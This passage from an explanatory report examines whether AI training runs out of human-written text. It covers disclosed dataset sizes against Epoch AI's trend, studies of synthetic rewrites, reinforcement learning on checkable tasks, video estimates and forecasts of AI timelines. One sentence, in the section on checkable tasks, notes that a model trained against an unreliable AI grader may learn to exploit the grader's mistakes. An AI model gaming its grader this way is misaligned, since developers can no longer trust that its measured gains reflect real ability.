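The 2.4-fold trend implies datasets of about 90 trillion tokens by late 2026. The next table compares the trend with the dataset sizes of major models. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from a table by Epoch AI, except the 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, which comes from Nesov. The 2026 figures come from the developers, including the report on *Motif 3* (2026), a model focused on Korean.

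| Model | Published | Tokens (trillion) | Trend at that date (trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 15 | 15 |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30 to 40 | 20 |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 | 20 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 16 | 25 |
| GLM-4.5 | August 2025 | 23 | 26 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | June 2026 | 33 | 56 |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 | 65 |

Demand was well above the projection in the spring of 2025. After that, the largest disclosed datasets stopped growing, and none of the 2026 models in the table has a dataset as large as Qwen3's. A maximum of 40 trillion tokens is less than half the 90 trillion projected for late 2026, and below the 47 trillion that the slowest growth rate in Epoch's interval would give.

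Epoch AI's newer growth estimate is higher, at 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, datasets would grow from 10 trillion tokens in mid-2024 to about 260 trillion by late 2026, which is even further from the disclosed figures. However, that rate describes language models in general, while the forecast is about the largest datasets. In the same table, dataset size grows from 0.37 trillion tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 to 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025, or about 2.5-fold a year, close to the rate in the 2024 paper.

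The disclosed sizes probably overstate how much distinct human text models use. Epoch's series is meant to count unique data points, according to Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), but developers often report all the tokens a model processed, including repeats. *GLM-5* describes sampling code by quality, so a training run can include good files more often than poor ones. It reports a 28% increase in unique code tokens over the previous version but gives no count of distinct tokens for the whole dataset.

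The totals also mix human and synthetic text. Alibaba, for example, used its Qwen2.5 models to generate trillions of the 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3. The number of distinct human tokens is therefore lower than the totals in the table, but nobody outside the companies can calculate by how much. Differences between tokenizers affect the totals less. Motif 3's tokenizer can merge several words into one token, and its 12.5 trillion tokens correspond to just over 15 trillion with other tokenizers.

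OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the dataset sizes of their best models, which leaves a larger gap in the evidence. Epoch AI had the same problem with GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra in its 2024 paper, and inferred about 13 trillion tokens from their compute. Its later table lists only 4.9 trillion for GPT-4, so such inferences can be far off.

The same table lists gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150 trillion tokens, more than four times any other entry. OpenAI has not published a training token count for the model. Dividing the listed compute by six times the model's 5.1 billion active parameters gives 160 trillion, so the table's figure probably comes from a similar calculation. A figure calculated this way counts repeated tokens more than once, and it would be too high if OpenAI spent some of the compute on other kinds of training.

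Training compute gives a rough idea of how much text the leading developers might be using. The largest training run in Epoch AI's current summary is xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 50 times the compute for DeepSeek-V4's larger model. For that budget, the Chinchilla rule gives about 40 trillion tokens, and Nesov's ratios for sparse models give 100 to 140 trillion. These figures are probably too high, because some of the compute in modern training goes to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and needs little human text. Still, they are high enough that undisclosed datasets could be at or above the trend, even though the disclosed ones are well below it.

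The compute-based projection has held up better than the dataset trend. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: fourfold to sixfold). If compute keeps growing at that pace from Grok 4's level, it would reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in mid-2028, the same year as in the original forecast. It would reach Nesov's 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in late 2026, so a developer that followed his ratio for very sparse models would already be close to using all the available text.

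## What could replace human text, and what the forecast means for AI timelines

How much running out of human-written text matters for AI progress depends on what else developers can train on. Villalobos and colleagues considered three main substitutes: text written by AI models, data other than text, and private text. They had few numbers on how well any of these would work, and most of the good evidence came out after their paper.

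### Text written by AI

AI models can easily write enough text. OpenAI's models reportedly wrote 100 billion words a day in early 2024. Over a year, that comes to 36.5 trillion words, or about 46 trillion tokens, more than any training dataset whose size a developer has disclosed. (Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report from September 2025, gives the figure as 100 billion tokens a day, which lowers the total by a fifth.)

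It is less clear how much a model can learn from such text. In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, in which each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output and the text becomes more and more uniform. Rare material disappears first. If a phrase makes up one in a million phrases of human text, there is a 37% chance that a training set of a million phrases won't include it. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data will then never write the phrase, and later generations can't recover it.

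Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that model collapse happens when developers replace the human text with synthetic text. If they keep the human text and add each new model's output to it, rare phrases stay in the dataset and the errors stop building up. Developers have no reason to delete their human text, so full collapse is unlikely. But synthetic text could still improve a model much less than the same amount of human text would.

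Recent experiments have measured the value of synthetic text, mostly by having a model rewrite existing documents in other words or in another format, such as questions and answers. The new model is then trained on the same facts in varied wording, which makes it harder to lower the loss just by memorising sentences.

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, trained models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters on a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. Whenever a model stopped improving, they retrained the rewriting model to favor material that the model in training hadn't yet learned, and added the new rewrites to the dataset. For the largest model, repeating 4 billion human tokens was worth as much as 22 billion distinct tokens, and adding rewrites raised that to 74 billion, a 3.4-fold gain. For the smallest model,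 the gain was 5.2-fold, but only 2.8-fold when they discarded the earlier rewrites each round, which fits Gerstgrasser and colleagues' advice to accumulate data.

These gains are probably too high as a measure of general learning. Yu and Xiong calculated them from average scores on nine tests, most of which were question-answering, and many of the rewrites were also questions and answers. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, rewrites closed only about 40% of the gap between repeating the same text and training on new text.

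Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, published in October, measured loss directly and extended the Chinchilla formula:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

R is the share of training tokens that are rewrites, and T is the number of distinct human tokens. E(R) is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It depends on R because rewrites differ from the ordinary text used for testing. F is a penalty for repeating the human text. Roberts and colleagues also counted the compute used for rewriting, at four FLOP per parameter of the rewriting model for each rewritten token.

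Their most relevant experiment limited models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters to 5 billion tokens of human text. The rewriting model was the same size as the model being trained and had seen the same 5 billion tokens, plus 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model as examples, so it had little outside knowledge to pass on. Models trained only on the human text got worse after about three passes over it. At every size, a mix of human text and rewrites beat the best model trained on human text alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% with enough compute for three passes to 71% with enough for 24.

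In a second experiment, human text was plentiful and an outside model with 1.7 billion parameters did the rewriting. The best share of rewrites in the training data rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP. A model trained with the larger budget was slightly worse than the rewriting model at predicting text on average, but it was better on 10 of 16 sources and used about a tenth of the rewriting model's training compute. A rewriter's ability therefore doesn't strictly limit how capable a model trained on its rewrites can become.

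Paraphrased text may help larger models less. Qin and colleagues (2026) projected that paraphrases stop helping models above 7 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues answer that rewrites improved their 22-billion-parameter model, but that model had plenty of human text and an outside rewriter, so the result doesn't show whether rewrites help when human text is scarce. Rewrites also helped less when the human text came from a different dataset.

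If Yu and Xiong's gains of 3.4 to 5.2 times held for the whole effective stock, they would delay its full use by 1.4 to 1.9 years at the historical growth rate. This estimate requires extrapolating from 4 billion human tokens to 100 trillion.

Compute is a smaller obstacle. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024), Epoch AI considered a developer who wants to train a model entirely on synthetic text, using ten times the compute of its current model. The current model has N parameters and trained on D tokens, which took 6ND FLOP. The new model needs √10 times as many tokens and takes 60ND FLOP to train. Epoch assumed that the current model can write text of the required quality by reasoning step by step, which takes ten times the usual compute per token. Generating the dataset then takes 2N × 10 × √10 × D, or about 63ND FLOP. The total is about double the compute needed to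 train on human text, and compute for the largest models doubles roughly every five months.

### Tasks that a computer can check

In mathematics and programming, reinforcement learning can turn compute into training data because answers are often much easier to check than to find. A program can run code against a set of tests or compare a final number with the known solution. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 1,000 attempts give about ten correct solutions, and the program discards the rest. Training on the correct solutions raises the model's success rate, and it can then move on to harder problems.

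Training on problems with checkable answers takes very little human text. According to *AI in 2030*, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on tens of millions of tokens of such human-written problems, from which the model generated trillions of tokens of attempts, or roughly 100,000 for each human token. But the generated tokens aren't equivalent to new human text, because a pass or fail gives at most one bit of information about an attempt, however long it is.

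The method also needs problems that the model solves only some of the time, because it has no successes to reinforce on problems it never solves and nothing to learn from those it always solves. In *A Stargate for Data* (July 2026), a post on his blog, the AI researcher Will DePue warns that developers are quickly running out of hard tasks too.

For work such as legal advice or fiction, no program can check whether an answer is right. Another AI model can grade the answer, but a model trained against an unreliable grader may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. Future progress therefore depends more on whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work than on how many tokens models can generate.

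### Images and video

To compare images with text, Villalobos and colleagues counted each image as 30 tokens and each second of video as one image. The figure of 30 is a middle value between one study's estimate that an image contains three tokens or more of information and the hundreds of tokens that image models often use. They estimated the stock of images at 300 trillion tokens, based on ten years of photographs, though many of these are private.

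The paper's estimate for video doesn't follow from its stated inputs. People upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about 0.95 trillion seconds a year. At 30 tokens per second, ten years of uploads would be about 280 trillion tokens, but the paper gives 100 trillion. YouTube has 7% of internet traffic, so dividing by 0.07 gives about 4,000 trillion tokens for all video. That is three times the paper's total of 1,350 trillion, which matches a rate of 10 tokens per second.

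| Estimate of all video | Seconds (trillion) | Tokens per second | Tokens (trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper, as printed | 135 | 10 (implied) | 1,350 |
| 2024 paper, from its stated inputs | 135 | 30 | 4,050 |
| Same video, speech only | 135 | 4 to 5 | 540 to 680 |
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | 10 | 22 | 220 |

The correction weakens the paper's claim that video is about as large a source as web text, since 4,000 trillion tokens is about eight times the 510 trillion on the indexed web. It has less effect on the forecast date. If images and video were as useful as text, adding them would delay full use of the available data by 2.6 years instead of 1.6.

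The other rows show how uncertain any such number is. Villalobos and colleagues noted that most of the useful information in video may be in speech, which would bring the total back to about the size of the indexed web. Epoch AI's later count of 10 trillion seconds is about what the 2024 paper's inputs give for YouTube alone. *AI in 2030* more optimistically suggests that non-text data could multiply the public stock by ten or more.

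All these totals rest on the assumption that a model learns as much from a token of video as from a token of text. Training on video helps a model understand video, but there is little evidence that it improves reasoning or writing. Villalobos and colleagues cite one study that found some benefit from training on an even mix of text and another kind of data.

### Private, paid and scanned text

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about 1,000 trillion tokens, and that messaging apps hold about as much again. They put Facebook alone at 100 trillion and Twitter at 17 trillion. Training on all of this text would delay the point at which AI developers use up the supply of human text by about a year and a half. They doubted that anyone could do so, because training on private messages would be a serious breach of privacy, the writing is probably worse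 than ordinary web text, and competing companies own different parts of it. WhatsApp also encrypts messages so that even its owner, Meta, can't read them.

Paying people to write would add little. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, every day for a year, would produce 70 trillion words, or about 88 trillion tokens. This would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, increase the projected 2028 stock by about a fifth, and delay its full use by less than three months.

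Books are also a small source. The Chinese technology site TMTPost reported in July 2026 that AI companies were buying used books in orders of 1,000 to 1 million copies, and that booksellers' sales had risen fivefold within months. At 100,000 words each, a million different books hold about 125 billion tokens, or 0.04% of the 2024 effective stock. Books are worth scanning for their quality and for knowledge that isn't online.

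The same is true of data made to order, such as expert solutions to hard problems or records of how people do a job. willdepue estimates that AI companies already pay outside suppliers about $7 billion a year for data, and expects them to spend over $100 billion a year by 2030, which would require spending to nearly double every year. 姚 reports that Snorkel AI, which used to sell software for labelling data and now sells finished datasets, tripled its valuation within a year to more than $3.5 billion.

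Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that the Chinese government has a 2028 plan to build national AI datasets, and that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content. If the usable text has the same mix of languages, only about 4 trillion tokens of the effective stock are in Chinese.

### Epoch AI's own forecasts to 2030

Two months after the 2024 paper, Epoch AI asked in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. At that rate, a training run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

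| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Minimum processing time | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030, and that power would become the limit first. Its estimate of the available data ranged from 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens of text, images, video and audio, excluding synthetic data. Under the Chinchilla rule, such a run needs about 820 trillion tokens, twice the text stock projected for 2028, so the conclusion already depended on data other than text.

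The top of Epoch's data range is too high. Epoch's illustration starts with 6,000 trillion tokens of text, images and video, doubles that by 2030, removes 80% as low quality, and multiplies the rest by ten to account for training on it ten times. But the repetition experiments suggest a multiplier closer to three, which would lower the total from 24,000 trillion to about 7,000 trillion. That is still far more than the 2030 training run would need.

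*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, reached a similar conclusion a year later for different reasons. It says developers may use all public human text before 2030, but data as a whole won't run out. By then, reasoning models had shown that synthetic data could work at scale, so the report's forecast relies on synthetic data, which the 2024 analysis had left out. The report forecasts that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest of 2025. It describes a loss of investment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or power as more credible reasons for a slowdown than a shortage of data.

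### The debate about timelines

People worried about running out of data before the 2024 forecast, but few thought a shortage was likely to stop progress. In 2022, Epoch informally estimated a 20% chance that a lack of data would cause a significant slowdown by 2040. In a 2023 podcast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that it would halt scaling at 10%.

The best-known warning came from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in a December 2024 talk, "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more" (quoted by Yu and Xiong). He expected the end of pretraining as developers then practised it, and suggested AI agents, synthetic data and more computation when a model answers as possible successors. People often cite the talk as a prediction that AI will slow down, which is a broader claim than he made.

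Vladimir Nesov predicted a slowdown in his 2025 post, with data as one of several causes. He expected growth in compute to slow at the end of the decade as funding reached its limits, at about the time that text ran out. He also suspected that reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a model has already learned from text, rather than creating new abilities. If he is right, training on checkable tasks can't replace human text for long.

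Similar arguments appeared in 2026. 姚 wrote that the easy gains from public data are gone, so adding parameters and compute no longer improves models proportionally, and cited a warning in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a shortage of data could limit future progress. DePue thinks current methods can automate most knowledge work, but only as fast as companies can collect data about each job. He thinks models would be as good at accounting or legal advice as they are at programming if they had equally good data.

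The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects very fast progress. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) bases its forecasts on the length of coding tasks that models can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. A data shortage would affect such a forecast only after slowing one of those trends.

In November, the group moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) relied on an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past (1.3 to 3 times is plausible), with about 80% of the speed-up due to AI. All the forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down.

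Capability scores were also rising quickly. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, up from the previous record of 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Scores have risen faster since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The new score was above even that faster trend, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is "just one data point".

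This is good evidence that a shortage of text had not stopped progress by late 2026. It also fits the view that reinforcement learning now produces some of the gains that used to come from larger text datasets, since the largest disclosed datasets stopped growing in 2025. But Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models score highest, don't disclose their datasets and may still be gaining from more human text. A combined score can also rise because models get better at mathematics and programming, even if they improve much less at work that is hard to check.

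Progress in 2026 also can't show what happens after developers have used all the available human-written text, which most versions of the forecast place in 2027 or later. If AI systems that can do research arrive in 2027, they could start looking for ways to learn more from the same text before the forecast's median date of 2028. If they arrive several years after that, developers will probably have to keep making progress with substitutes for human text in the meantime.
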